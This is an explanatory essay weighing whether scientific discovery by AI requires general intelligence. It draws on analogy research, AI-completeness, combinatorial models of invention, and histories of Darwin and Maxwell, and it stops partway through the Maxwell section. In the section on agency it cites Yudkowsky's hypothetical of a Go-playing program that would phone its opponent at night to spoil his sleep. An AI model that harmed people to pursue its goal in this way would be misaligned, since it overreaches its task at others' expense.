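# Distant analogies, everyday experience and the case that scientific discovery needs general intelligence

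## The question and the terms it uses

Scientists sometimes solve a problem in one field with an idea from another field or from ordinary life. In 1911, for example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford concluded that an atom has a tiny, heavy centre, the nucleus. Teachers have long explained the rest of the atom by comparing it to the solar system, with light electrons circling the nucleus like planets and an attractive force keeping them from flying off. Someone who knows how planets move can then use that knowledge to describe atoms. This kind of borrowing underlies an argument about artificial intelligence (AI), which is that a machine able to do all of science would need general knowledge, and therefore general intelligence, because useful ideas can come from anywhere.

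### How an analogy works

Much later work on analogy builds on the account that the psychologist Dedre Gentner gave in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). The source, which Gentner calls the base, is the familiar domain that supplies the idea, and the target is the problem domain that receives it. In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, the solar system is the source and the atom is the target. To follow the analogy, a person pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, then carries statements about the source over to the target, replacing each object with its counterpart. "The planet revolves around the sun" becomes "the electron revolves around the nucleus". The pairing of objects is called the object mapping, while the full mapping also includes the relations. Some people may see the matching relations first and use them to work out which objects correspond.

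When people compare the atom to the solar system, they ignore much of what they know about the sun. Gentner explains what they ignore by the logical form of each statement. An attribute describes a single object, as in "the sun is yellow". A relation connects two or more objects, as in "the sun attracts the planet". In an analogy, people drop attributes and try to keep relations, which is why they don't expect the nucleus to be yellow. Shared relations are the relations that hold on both sides of the analogy.

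That rule alone leaves a puzzle. The sun is more massive than a planet, and it is also hotter than a planet. Both statements are relations, yet only the one about mass carries over. Gentner's explanation is that "more massive than" belongs to a connected system of relations and "hotter than" does not. For the sun ($s$) and a planet ($p$), Newton's laws describe the system:

$$F = \frac{G\,m_s m_p}{R^2} = m_s a_s = m_p a_p$$

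Here $F$ is the force between the two bodies, $R$ the distance between them, $m$ mass, $a$ acceleration and $G$ a constant. A change in one part changes the others. Weaken the attraction and the distance grows; make the planet the heavier body and the sun will circle the planet. For the nucleus ($n$) and an electron ($e$) the equations have the same form, except that electric charge $q$ replaces mass in the expression for the force, with another constant $k$:

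$$F = \frac{k\,q_n q_e}{R^2} = m_n a_n = m_e a_e$$

Temperature appears in neither line. According to Gentner's systematicity principle, people drawing an analogy are more likely to carry over a relation connected to other relations by links such as "causes" or "implies" than one that stands alone.

The theory also distinguishes analogy from other comparisons. Calling a distant star and its planets another solar system is a literal similarity, because both attributes and relations match. "A sunflower looks like the sun" matches only attributes, and Gentner holds that such comparisons explain little. An analogy has many shared relations but few shared attributes, so its objects can be as different as a star and a nucleus.

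These rules all refer to the form of a person's knowledge, not its subject. If that is right, one matching procedure works in every field, and a thinker is limited by which domains he or she knows well enough to describe in terms of relations. However, Gentner (2025) reports in *Analogy* that some researchers think analogies about causes need different mental processes from analogies in perception or mathematics.

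### Retrieval, mapping and selection

The 2025 article puts retrieval first, since a source has to come to mind before anyone can map it onto a target. Mapping comes next in its account, followed by evaluation.

Retrieval means bringing a useful source to mind, or finding it in a literature, when nobody has pointed to it. A student whose teacher says that the atom resembles the solar system retrieves nothing, because the teacher has supplied the source. Gentner conjectured in 1983 that the most useful sources may also be the hardest to notice. A case that shares both objects and relations with the problem comes to mind easily, but so much of it matches that the learner cannot tell which features matter. An analogy between unlike things is harder to find because the objects differ, but once the learner has it, the few features that match are likely to be the important ones.

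Selection means telling the few useful combinations of ideas from the many useless ones. Gentner uses "evaluation" to mean selection applied to a single analogy. The correspondences must be consistent with one another, and the conclusions must not contradict what people already know about the target. If the thinker has a goal, the conclusions should also be relevant to it. The planetary model of the atom conflicted with known facts. According to the physics of Rutherford's day, a circling charge radiates energy, so the electron should spiral into the nucleus almost at once. Niels Bohr kept the orbits in 1913 by adding a rule that forbade this, and physicists gave up definite orbits when they developed quantum mechanics in the 1920s.

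A person or a machine may do one of these steps well and another badly, and what the experimenter provides determines which step a test measures. If the experimenter provides both domains and asks for the correspondences, the test measures mapping. To measure retrieval, the experimenter has to provide only the problem and wait for the subject to think of an analogy. A test can measure selection only if there are bad analogies to reject.

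### Near and far analogies

An analogy is near when its source lies in the same field as the target or a closely related one, and far when the source lies in a remote field. Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, give an example of a far analogy produced by a language model. It pairs sources of electrical activity in the brain with the points where earthquakes begin, brain tissue with the earth's crust and mantle, and electrical signals with seismic waves. In both cases, hidden sources send waves through an uneven medium that weakens them, and sensors outside pick up the mixture. The candidate idea taken from seismology is a method for locating earthquakes that compares pairs of them at the same recording stations, so that errors from the unknown rock along their common path cancel out.

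That analogy is clearly far, but many others are harder to place. In *The Meaning of "Near" and "Far"*, Fu, Chan and colleagues (2013) point out that researchers usually treat near and far as two categories, although distance is a continuum and different studies draw the line at different points. The same analogy might therefore be far in one study and near in another, and two studies can appear to disagree about the value of far analogies when they have tested different distances.

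Fu and colleagues tried to measure distance more rigorously by computing it from the text of patents. They drew 45 mechanical patents at random, measured how similar their wording was, and had an algorithm arrange them in a branching structure. Then they located a design problem in the structure. Patents in the same cluster as the problem or one step away counted as near, and patents three steps away counted as far. The procedure is explicit and repeatable, but even the far patents were mechanical, and none was as remote from the problem as earthquakes are from the brain. After putting the material from one of their earlier studies into similar structures, they concluded that what counts as near or far depends on the pool of possible sources.

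Each way of measuring distance has problems. A measure based on wording gives the same distance in both directions, but people, in an example from Fu and colleagues, think of "cat" on hearing "meow" more readily than the reverse. Shen and colleagues had a language model score both the distance between fields and the quality of analogies, and checked the quality scores against human preferences. Distances also change with time. Optics and electricity were largely separate subjects until James Clerk Maxwell joined them in the 1860s, but a physicist who connects them today is linking neighboring subjects. A historian who judges distance by how the sciences are divided now will therefore underestimate how distant some old borrowings were. Everyday experiences, such as watching cream swirl in coffee, fit none of these scales well because they belong to no field.

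### AI-complete problems

The claim that science needs general intelligence is a claim that science is AI-complete. A problem is AI-complete if nobody can fully solve it without solving general, human-level intelligence. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term in the 1980s, on the model of "NP-complete", which mathematicians apply to a family of problems so closely linked that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes an AI-complete problem as "just too hard" and gives two examples, seeing as well as a human and using language as well as a human. By 2003, the date of that wording, every attempt at these problems had failed because of the amount of background information they seemed to require, even though they look like separate engineering jobs.

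LessWrong's *AI-complete*, an entry on a discussion site about reasoning and AI, puts language in the class for the same reason: understanding arbitrary sentences seems to take broad general knowledge. The argument about science applies similar reasoning to discoveries.

Several researchers have tried to define "AI-complete" mathematically. *Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) proposed a model of computation that includes a human. *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (Yampolskiy, 2012) imagined a "human oracle", a function that can do whatever any human mind can do. A problem is then AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a fast procedure can convert every other problem the oracle can solve into it. The Turing test, in which a machine has to converse as a human would, qualifies because the examiner may ask anything, but chess does not, because a board position can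 encode only a little information. Yampolskiy puts computer programming in a related class, "AI-hard", because it includes tasks that no human is known to be able to do. By the same reasoning, science as a whole would count as AI-hard, because it includes unsolved problems.

Nobody can write down the human oracle, however, and in ordinary use "AI-complete" still expresses a judgement about difficulty. Applied to science, that judgement concerns a whole class of problems, so a narrow program that makes one discovery, or even many, does not refute it. The judgement can also go out of date. Researchers used to list machine translation among the AI-complete problems, but language models now translate routinely. Either those models have a good part of general intelligence or translation never needed it, and the label does not help decide which.

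### Breadth, reasoning, scaffolds and agency

"General intelligence" covers several abilities that need not occur together. One is breadth of usable knowledge, across fields and ordinary life. Another is general reasoning ability, the capacity to draw sound conclusions about unfamiliar problems in any subject. A bright child may reason well but know little, and an encyclopedia covers many subjects but cannot reason about them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform "a wide variety of tasks". Such systems have a good measure of both abilities, but the definition does not require them to have projects of their own.

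An agent scaffold is software that lets a model work on a task in many steps. It calls the model, runs the code the model writes, returns the results and calls the model again. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* describes such a pipeline, which takes machine-learning research from the idea to the finished paper. The first version built on code templates written by people, while the second starts from a broad research direction. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve pair a model that generates programs with an automatic scorer. They have found new mathematical constructions and algorithms, but a person must formulate the problem and supply the scorer, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes.

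General agency is the ability to choose goals and pursue them over long periods in many kinds of setting, learning on the way. A doctoral student exercises it by dropping a thesis topic because an instrument has shown something odd, then spending four years finding out why. A scaffold does not by itself amount to general agency, even if it runs for a week without help, because someone else set the task and the system cannot decide whether it was worth doing. The boundary is not sharp, since a system has almost no choice of goal when told to prove a particular lemma but a good deal when told to find out something interesting about proteins.

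A machine can also find things out without having either breadth or general agency. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes Adam, a robot built to study yeast, which produced knowledge that no human had supplied, even though its engineers had fixed its model of the organism, its laboratory tests and the range of its search in advance. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses "co-scientist" for a system that shares research tasks with human scientists, who keep at least one of four: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, carrying out the experiments and interpreting the results.

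### How a language model comes by its breadth

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers first train it to predict each next word, or piece of a word, in passages of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct words more likely. The developers repeat this over trillions of words from books, research papers and websites. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram describes such systems as trained step by step from examples, which may include a large body of scientific writing or records of what happens in the world.

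This procedure gives the network broad knowledge as a by-product. To predict the next word in a paper on enzymes, a recipe or an argument about blocked drains, the network has to learn something about each subject. Its training text covers a wider range than any person has read. Later training on example answers, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions shapes how the model uses that knowledge. Most of its knowledge of everyday life is second-hand, drawn from what people have written or photographed.

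A model of this kind computes only when it receives an input. Between requests it does not work on a problem or come across anything relevant to it. In ordinary use the numbers set in training do not change, so the model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless some software stores the text and supplies it again. The wording of a request can therefore supply part of an analogy. Someone who asks how a brain signal resembles an earthquake has already retrieved the comparison, and the model only has to map one onto the other. A scaffold extends a single request over many steps and may add a memory, but someone still has to make the request.

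### The question in two parts

The claim that discovery needs broad knowledge has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, some discoveries depend on a distant source and the rest come from within their own field, so a machine with narrow knowledge would miss some discoveries but could make the others. On the strong reading, distant sources matter so often, and so unpredictably, that no narrower stock of knowledge would be enough for science as a whole. One person need not have all of this knowledge, since a laboratory's staff or a body of literature can cover more than any one person knows.

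If discovery needs broad knowledge, does it also need general agency, or is it enough for a system with that knowledge to work on problems that others give it? The answer depends largely on where discovery begins and ends. A model that never chooses a goal could in principle solve a problem that somebody has already stated. But scientists also notice problems, decide which ones deserve years of work, and abandon approaches that aren't working. If these tasks are part of discovery, the question is whether the machine itself must do them.

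## Theoretical arguments that discovery needs a general mind

On the strong reading, a machine that is to do all of science needs nearly everything people know. The reasoning behind that reading has four steps:

1. Some discoveries use knowledge from a distant field or from ordinary life.
2. Before a discovery, nobody can tell which knowledge it will use.
3. So a machine able to make every discovery must have all of that knowledge.
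4. A machine that has all of it, and can put it to use, is generally intelligent.

If some discoveries depend on distant knowledge, a machine without that knowledge cannot make every discovery. This is true even if only one discovery in a thousand depends on, say, a fact about beehives. But no human scientist can make every discovery either, and a machine that missed one in a thousand would still be extraordinarily useful. How much a narrow machine would miss depends on how often distant knowledge matters, and finding that out takes evidence as well as logic.

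A larger problem for the argument is that using an idea doesn't show that it was needed. Werner Heisenberg arrived at quantum mechanics in 1925 by calculating with tables of the frequencies and strengths of the light that atoms emit. Erwin Schrödinger arrived at an equivalent theory months later, guided by an analogy between mechanics and optics. If Schrödinger had known no optics, physics would still have had Heisenberg's version. The argument works only if some discoveries can't practicably be made without distant knowledge, which is much harder to show than that scientists borrow ideas from distant fields.

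### Poincaré on distant combinations

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave an early version of the claim about distant knowledge in his 1908 essay *L'Invention Mathématique*. He argued that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but nearly all of them are of no interest, so inventing means choosing among them. He wrote that the most fertile combinations often join elements from domains that are far apart, but that bringing together the most unlike things possible is not enough, because most such combinations are "entirely sterile". On this account, a distant combination is less likely to succeed but more valuable if it does.

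His evidence was his own work on functions he named Fuchsian. He had put the subject aside for a geological excursion when, stepping onto an omnibus in Coutances, he realised that the transformations he had been using were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. Later, walking on a cliff by the sea, he saw that the same geometry applied to a problem in arithmetic he had failed to solve. Both connections are between branches of mathematics, so they are good evidence that knowing a lot of mathematics helps a mathematician, but no evidence that knowing about unrelated things such as beehives does.

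Poincaré also thought that no machine could do this work, because the rules for choosing are too fine to put into words and mathematicians feel them as a sense of beauty. His argument fails for machines that learn from examples, since their makers don't have to state the rules. By his own account, he could not add without making mistakes and would have been a poor chess player. If he was right about himself, the sense of beauty he used to choose good mathematics was a specialist's and far from general.

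### The honeycombed dam

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gives a more everyday example. Bees make hives and beavers make dams by instinct, and neither can use the other's skill. A human can learn about both and imagine an enormous dam strengthened from within by honeycomb cells. Yudkowsky uses "general intelligence" to mean this capacity to learn a huge variety of subjects that evolution never built in as instincts.

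The example is more about learning than knowledge, since the human in it was not born knowing about hives or dams and learns about both by observation. A mind that learns well enough could start out narrow and acquire the knowledge it needs, provided it has some idea where to look. The example also stops at imagining the dam. Nobody has built it, and an engineer would still have to work out whether the benefits of a honeycomb structure justified the concrete required.

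Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focuses on how a scientist decides what to think about. A program that plays the board game Go considers only board positions. The physical world is too complicated to simulate in full, so a scientist has to model it at several levels of detail and decide which levels and features are relevant to the question. Most possible thoughts about a problem are useless, and a reasoner that chooses badly among them can spend a lifetime on trivia. A Go program's heuristics, or rules of thumb, for ignoring what doesn't matter can be specific to Go, but Bensinger reasons that science raises so many kinds of problem that its heuristics have to be very general.

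This argument is about selection, and it would hold even if every discovery drew only on its own field. But Bensinger suspects that someone could in principle build a narrow system that matched capable humans across all the work of one hard science without having the machinery to reason about the others. He expects engineers to find general reasoners first, much as evolution did. Given that concession, his argument is a forecast about engineering, which cannot show that science is AI-complete.

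Poincaré's sense of beauty counts against Bensinger's argument, because it is a heuristic for ignoring what is irrelevant that works in only one field. Bensinger could answer that nobody is born with this sense, and that Poincaré developed it through a general ability to learn. Both points may be correct, in which case producing a specialist requires a general learner even though the resulting specialist can be quite narrow.

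In *Building an AI Polymath*, the astrophysicist Shirley Ho (2026) argues that the things scientists study cross the boundaries between fields. A planetary system, for example, involves orbits, atmospheric chemistry and radiation. Ho grants that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, revolutionized biology while staying specialized, but she calls a model trained on data from across the natural sciences "epistemologically necessary". Her evidence supports a more modest claim. In early tests, models first trained on biological fluids or ocean simulations did better on aerodynamics or astrophysics. All of these problems involve flowing fluids, so they are more alike than the names of their fields suggest. Ho, who founded a research group to build such models, says researchers still have to work out how to measure the gain.

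### Counting the combinations

The claim that nobody can tell beforehand which knowledge will help gets much of its force from the number of possibilities. With $n$ ideas, each can pair with $n-1$ others, and counting each pair only once gives

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. A thousand ideas make 499,500 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion. Someone who gave each of those a minute's thought, day and night, would need about 950,000 years. The formula also shows what narrowness costs. A person who knows a tenth of the million ideas can form only about a hundredth of the pairs.

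Poincaré doubted that any mind runs through all possible combinations of ideas, even unconsciously. He compared ideas to hooked atoms hanging on a wall. Deliberate work on a problem sets some of them moving, and these can then link up with one another or with atoms still at rest. The thinker picked the moving atoms because they seemed likely to help, so every combination contains at least one sensible choice. If the work sets 100 out of a million ideas moving, the number of possible pairs falls from 500 billion to about 100 million.

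The problem usually suggests one half of the pair, so thinkers have some guidance beforehand, but the other half can still be any of the million. Poincaré's mechanism saves an enormous amount of searching, but it doesn't much reduce the breadth a thinker needs.

### Why selection is the limit

In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) built a theory of economic growth in which inventors combine two existing ideas, spend resources on developing the result, and sometimes get a new idea that can be combined with others. His example is Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials as the filament of a light bulb. Once the bulb existed, other inventors could use it in a desk lamp or a headlight.

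The economist Matt Clancy works through the consequences with made-up numbers in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. He starts with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs, and supposes that 1% of pairs yield a new idea. Testing them all produces 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untested, and those yield about 61 more ideas. Growth is slow for several rounds and then explodes. The number of untested pairs is still below two million in the fifth round but exceeds 150 million in the sixth. At $1 million per test, the entire US GDP of 2020 would have paid for only 21 million tests.

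From then on, the supply of possible ideas has no effect on the pace of invention. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is people's capacity to turn abundant potential ideas into usable ones. In his model, selection is expensive and rather crude, because inventors find out which pairs work by paying to develop them.

Clancy's numbers weaken the claim that science needs all knowledge. About 6,500 ideas make 21 million pairs, which is as many as the whole economy could test in a year. If one pair in a hundred works, regardless of which fields its ideas come from, an inventor with 6,500 ideas would gain nothing from more breadth. Breadth helps only if distant pairs are more fruitful than near ones, as Poincaré believed, or if the good near pairs run out.

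Whether more breadth leads to more discoveries also depends on how much it costs to tell good combinations from bad. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a later model by the economist Charles Jones in which people sort through all the combinations at no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. The quality of combinations follows a bell curve, so improvements get harder to find. About one combination in six beats a technology one standard deviation above average, but fewer than one in three million beats a technology five standard deviations above. Progress continues because the stock of ideas keeps growing, and every extra combination is another chance at a very good one.

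Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, make that dependence explicit. They count combinations of any size, so a researcher with access to $K$ ideas has $2^K$ of them, most of them worthless. By Clancy's reckoning, 266 ideas are enough to give as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. One parameter in their model sets how strongly discoveries respond to the number of combinations. At its lowest value, discoveries rise only with the logarithm of that number:

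$$\text{discoveries} \propto \ln\left(2^K\right) = K \ln 2$$

Doubling the researcher's knowledge then squares the number of combinations but only doubles the number of discoveries.

### Discovery as search within one field

The opposing theory is that discovery is ordinary problem solving. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, and the computer scientist Pat Langley held that scientists solve problems the way other people do, though their problems are different and sometimes harder (Battleday and Gershman, 2024, *Artificial intelligence for science*). On this view, a solver starts from a statement of the problem and uses heuristics to search through possible answers. To test the idea, Simon, Langley and their collaborators wrote programs that reproduced famous discoveries.

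Their program BACON rediscovered Johannes Kepler's third law of planetary motion. It started with each planet's distance from the sun, $D$, and the time it takes to orbit, $P$, and looked for a combination of the two that stays constant. When two quantities rise together, BACON tries their ratio, and when one rises as the other falls, it tries their product. The table shows the steps for three planets, with distances in multiples of the earth's and times in years.

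| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun, $D$, and its orbital period, $P$, rise together, so the program divides one by the other to get $D/P$. This ratio falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets $D^2/P$. That rises as $D/P$ falls, so it multiplies those two and gets $D^3/P^2$, which is the same for every planet. With only these two rules and two columns of numbers, and nothing from another field, the program finds a law that Newton later explained with his theory of gravity.

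A later program, STAHLp, dealt with chemical theories. Donald Rose and Langley gave it two beliefs from the 18th century. The first was that mercury consists of calx of mercury (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought metals lose on heating. The second was that the calx consists of mercury and a colourless gas. Substituting the first belief into the second gives a calx that consists of itself plus phlogiston plus the gas, which is absurd. STAHLp detects the contradiction, lists possible repairs and picks the one that disturbs the fewest other beliefs. In this case, the repair adds the gas, oxygen, to the mercury side of the first belief.

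Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, objected that programs such as BACON start from descriptions that people wrote by hand. BACON was given distance and time as the quantities to compare, whereas Kepler had to choose them himself, having earlier spent years trying to fit the planets' distances to a nest of geometrical solids. On this view, the programmers, who knew the answer, had already done the difficult part of the discovery.

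The history of oxygen supports them. Battleday and Gershman point out that most chemists in continental Europe did not believe that air entered into chemical combinations, so "oxygen" could not have been on their list of ingredients. Antoine Lavoisier had to widen chemistry to include air before he could balance the weights. Rose and Langley also chose two convenient facts from many inconsistent observations, some of which suggested that metals other than lead gained no weight on heating. Battleday and Gershman call a fully specified search the "easy problem" of science and framing the problem the "hard problem". In 2024, they judged that existing discovery programs could not solve the hard problem.

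Chalmers and colleagues went further and argued that no separate module could supply ready-made descriptions to a reasoning program, because perceiving a situation and drawing analogies about it shape each other. Researchers in Gentner's tradition disagree. They treat mapping as distinct from forming the descriptions, and have since built a model that generates its descriptions automatically from the same material that human subjects see. Douglas Hofstadter's own programs were open to a similar complaint, because the designer writes the small pieces of code they run on, called codelets, in advance, as Burns (1995) noted in *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, a review of Hofstadter's book.

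The objection to BACON is valid, since finding a formula in a prepared table is only part of what Kepler did. But it gives less support to the claim that discovery needs broad knowledge. Lavoisier's great step was to redraw the boundary of his own subject and measure what others had ignored, and on Battleday and Gershman's account he needed no idea from a remote field to do so. A machine might need to frame its own problems and still need to know only chemistry.

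### Pooling knowledge, and how general people are

Even if discovery requires nearly all knowledge, a single mind doesn't have to hold it all. Each researcher can access a shrinking share of human knowledge, and researchers form teams partly to compensate. Agrawal and colleagues include such teams in their model.

Pooling is harder than it sounds, however. If a million ideas are divided equally among ten specialists, with no overlap, only about 10% of the possible pairs are known to a single person. The other 90% are available only if two specialists talk and one recognises that the other's idea would help. A team of narrow programs would face the same difficulty, unless another program did the matching. If the team as a whole could do everything a general intelligence can, a defender of the argument might say that the team is the general intelligence. That would save the conclusion, but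 it would no longer be about a single mind.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) offer a more extreme version, in which a whole society does the inventing and nobody needs much foresight. People combine or modify the goods around them and occasionally produce something useful. In their model, this process inevitably produces a very long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff, which they identify with the Industrial Revolution. They say the process has been going on for at least 200,000 years, so tinkering may substitute for a broad mind only when there is a great deal of time.

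Human scientists may also be a poor model of generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that evolution adapted people to a limited range of tasks, and that people feel general because they cannot see their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, plays much worse than a modern program that is not hard to write. If people with such limited abilities produced all of existing science, science cannot require generality in any strict sense.

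Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning method is best for every problem. But scientific problems have patterns, unlike most possible problems. For example, the equations for gravity and electric attraction have the same form, so knowing one helps with the other. In any case, an AI-complete problem is defined as one that takes human-level intelligence, so a defender can accept that humans are specialised and ask only for a machine that is as adaptable as they are.

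### From knowledge to agency

None of the four steps is about goals. A machine could have every fact in every library, and reason well about them, without ever choosing what to work on. The conclusion that discovery needs general agency therefore requires another premise.

Yudkowsky views general intelligence as the ability to learn about many domains and to make plans that run across them. A program with a strong enough goal of winning at Go, and an understanding of the world, might telephone its opponent at night to spoil his sleep. To find that plan, it would have to know about telephones and people. In this example, knowledge of many fields and planning across them go together because the program has a goal in the world outside the board. A machine that a scientist asks why a metal gains weight can use chemistry, physics and kitchen experience to answer without any such goal. Yudkowsky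 himself says it is disputed how close a system that only makes predictions or draws up plans for people is to a general agent.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat AI as an aid to searching through combinations and expect scientists to keep supplying judgment, which they define to include the ability to make analogies fluidly. They assume this will hold for the next ten years or so, but do not rule out that machines will acquire such judgment.

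Poincaré's story suggests how much freedom a discoverer may need. For fifteen days he tried to prove that functions like the Fuchsian ones could not exist. Then, after a sleepless night, he had established that a class of them did. A machine assigned the same task would have had to abandon the result it was told to prove, and perhaps to judge the opposite result worth pursuing. That requires more freedom than BACON had, but much less than a person has in choosing to become a mathematician.

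## Historical discoveries that borrowed from another field

Schrödinger borrowed from optics, but Heisenberg reached the same physics without it, so a case history has to show more than that the discoverer borrowed an idea. The best evidence comes from documents written at the time, because scientists often misremember how they got an idea. A historian also needs to know how far the source was from the discoverer's own training, which may be much less than the distance between the two fields. It is harder to find out whether anyone could have reached the result without the borrowed idea, but an independent discovery by another route is strong evidence that someone could. The source of the distant knowledge also matters, because if a colleague or a popular book supplied it, the discoverer didn't need to have it in advance.

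### Darwin, Wallace and Malthus

Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection drew on geology, animal breeding and economics. *Do It Like Darwin*, a 2026 post, uses his theory as an example to argue that AI could make discoveries from existing data. The geologist Charles Lyell had explained mountains as the product of small changes over immense periods, and according to the post, Darwin explained species in the same way. He then compared the breeder, who chooses which animals reproduce, with the environment, which has a similar effect without choosing anything. *Do It Like Darwin* argues that all the pieces were available by 1838 and somebody only had to put them together.

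Geology was hardly a distant field for Darwin, however. He had spent much of his voyage on the *Beagle* studying rocks, and by 1838 he was a secretary of the Geological Society of London. The post's author at first doubted that Darwin had gathered geological evidence himself, but withdrew the point when a reader objected.

Darwin was less familiar with breeding, and other people supplied many of the facts. In the summer of 1838, he recorded in *Notebook D* what his cousin William Fox knew about crosses between breeds of cat and between dogs and foxes. John Bachman, an American clergyman and naturalist, told him about the hybrid ducks he raised for food, and the family coachman gave an opinion on half-bred cows.

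In *Darwin, Malthus, and Selection*, the historian Sandra Herbert (1971) found that Darwin's notebooks do not support his later account of breeding as his starting point. Darwin gave that account in April 1859 in a letter to Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently. He wrote that domesticated plants and animals had taught him that selection was the means of change, and that when he then read Thomas Malthus on population he saw at once how to apply the principle. But the notebooks show that two weeks before reading Malthus, he still ranked a structure formed by long habit above a mere monstrosity that breeders had propagated. Earlier that summer he had treated picking as a difference between domestic and wild breeds, noting that people pick out individuals in almost every domestic breed, whereas in a really natural breed "not one is picked out". Herbert concludes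 that discovering natural selection made the comparison with breeding much clearer to him.

The evidence that Darwin borrowed from Malthus is much better. Malthus, an economist, had argued that people multiply faster than their food supply. A population that doubles every 25 years is 16 times as large after a century, so famine and other checks must hold it down. Darwin applied this to animals in a notebook entry dated 28 September 1838, which Friends of Darwin's *28-Sep-1838* reproduces. He reasoned that each species must lose about the same number every year to hawks, cold and other causes. He described the pressure as "a force like a hundred thousand wedges", driving adapted structures into the gaps in nature and thrusting out weaker ones.

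Historians did not have that entry until 1967, when editors published pages that had been missing from the notebooks. Gavin de Beer, who edited them, had earlier argued that Darwin had no need of Malthus, citing as evidence a sentence about slightly favoured forms getting the upper hand. Because a date was missing, Darwin seemed to have written the sentence before he read Malthus, when in fact he wrote it afterwards.

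Lyell had already written of a "universal struggle for existence," but Malthus led Darwin to look for competition between individuals of the same species. As Herbert explains, Lyell was thinking mainly of species competing with other species, and he assumed that most species produce about as many young as they need to keep up their numbers. Malthus wrote about the terrible losses within a single species. Lyell was the source closest to Darwin's training and had given him the idea of a struggle between species, but Herbert thinks this also made Darwin less likely to notice the competition within a species.

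Malthus's essay is about economics, but it opens with plants and animals crowding one another out. It was also a famous book that an educated person might pick up for any reason. Darwin wrote in his autobiography that he read it "for amusement" (quoted in Carr, 2017, *Malthus On Population*). He had met Malthus's ideas years before he saw a use for them. Since the *Beagle* voyage he had owned two works by the explorer Alexander von Humboldt that cite Malthus, and Herbert found that he marked other passages in them but not those.

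Wallace's discovery of natural selection is a rough test of which sources the theory needed, because he evidently made it while rejecting the analogy with breeding. In the essay he sent Darwin in 1858, he argued that we can infer nothing about wild varieties from domestic animals. He also calculated that a pair of birds could have nearly ten million descendants within fifteen years, so most must die young. He did not name Malthus in the essay, but he later said he had remembered Malthus's argument during a fever in the Malay Archipelago, more than a decade after reading it.

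### Maxwell's fluid, vortices and equations

James Clerk Maxwell used two physical models to develop his theory of electricity and magnetism before he reached a form that needed neither. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, present the theory as a classic case of borrowing between conceptually distant domains. Maxwell's own papers show the borrowing in more detail.

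Maxwell began with the work of Michael Faraday, who had pictured magnets and electric charges as surrounded by lines of force, like the curves that iron filings form around a magnet. Faraday used no advanced mathematics. Maxwell wanted to calculate with the lines without committing himself to a theory of what they were, and in 1856 he proposed using "physical analogies". *Maxwell's Early Unitary View of Electricity and Fluid Mechanics* quotes his definition of a physical analogy as a "partial similarity between the laws of one science and those of another". In his example, replacing a centre of attraction with a source of heat, and potential with temperature, turns the solution to a problem about attraction into the solution to a problem about heat.

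For Faraday's lines he used an imaginary fluid that has no mass, cannot be compressed and meets resistance as it moves. Suppose that a small source pours out a volume $S$ of this fluid every second, equally in all directions. At distance $r$ the fluid has to pass through a sphere of area $4\pi r^2$, so its speed is

$$v = \frac{S}{4\pi r^2}$$

At twice the distance the speed is a quarter as great, and the force between electric charges weakens in just the same way. If the resistance is $c$ times the speed, then $c$ also fixes how quickly the pressure $p$ falls with distance:

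$$\frac{dp}{dr} = -cv \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{cS}{4\pi r}$$

The pressure halves when the distance doubles, as electric potential does. The mapping is as follows.

| Electricity | Flow of heat | Imaginary fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Positive charge | Source of heat | Source of fluid |
| Potential | Temperature | Pressure |
| Strength of the electric force | Rate of heat flow | Speed of the fluid |
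| Line of force | Path of the heat | Path of the fluid |

Maxwell had help in finding this source. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had published the comparison between electricity and heat as a teenager, and an obituary, *James Clerk Maxwell (1831-1879)*, says that Maxwell "confessedly adopted" the idea of the fluid from it. Maxwell had also learned about fluid motion at Cambridge, as part of applied mathematics. The obituarist remembered seeing most of the manuscript in 1853, but that is probably too early, because Maxwell wrote to Thomson in February 1854 to ask how to start reading about electricity.

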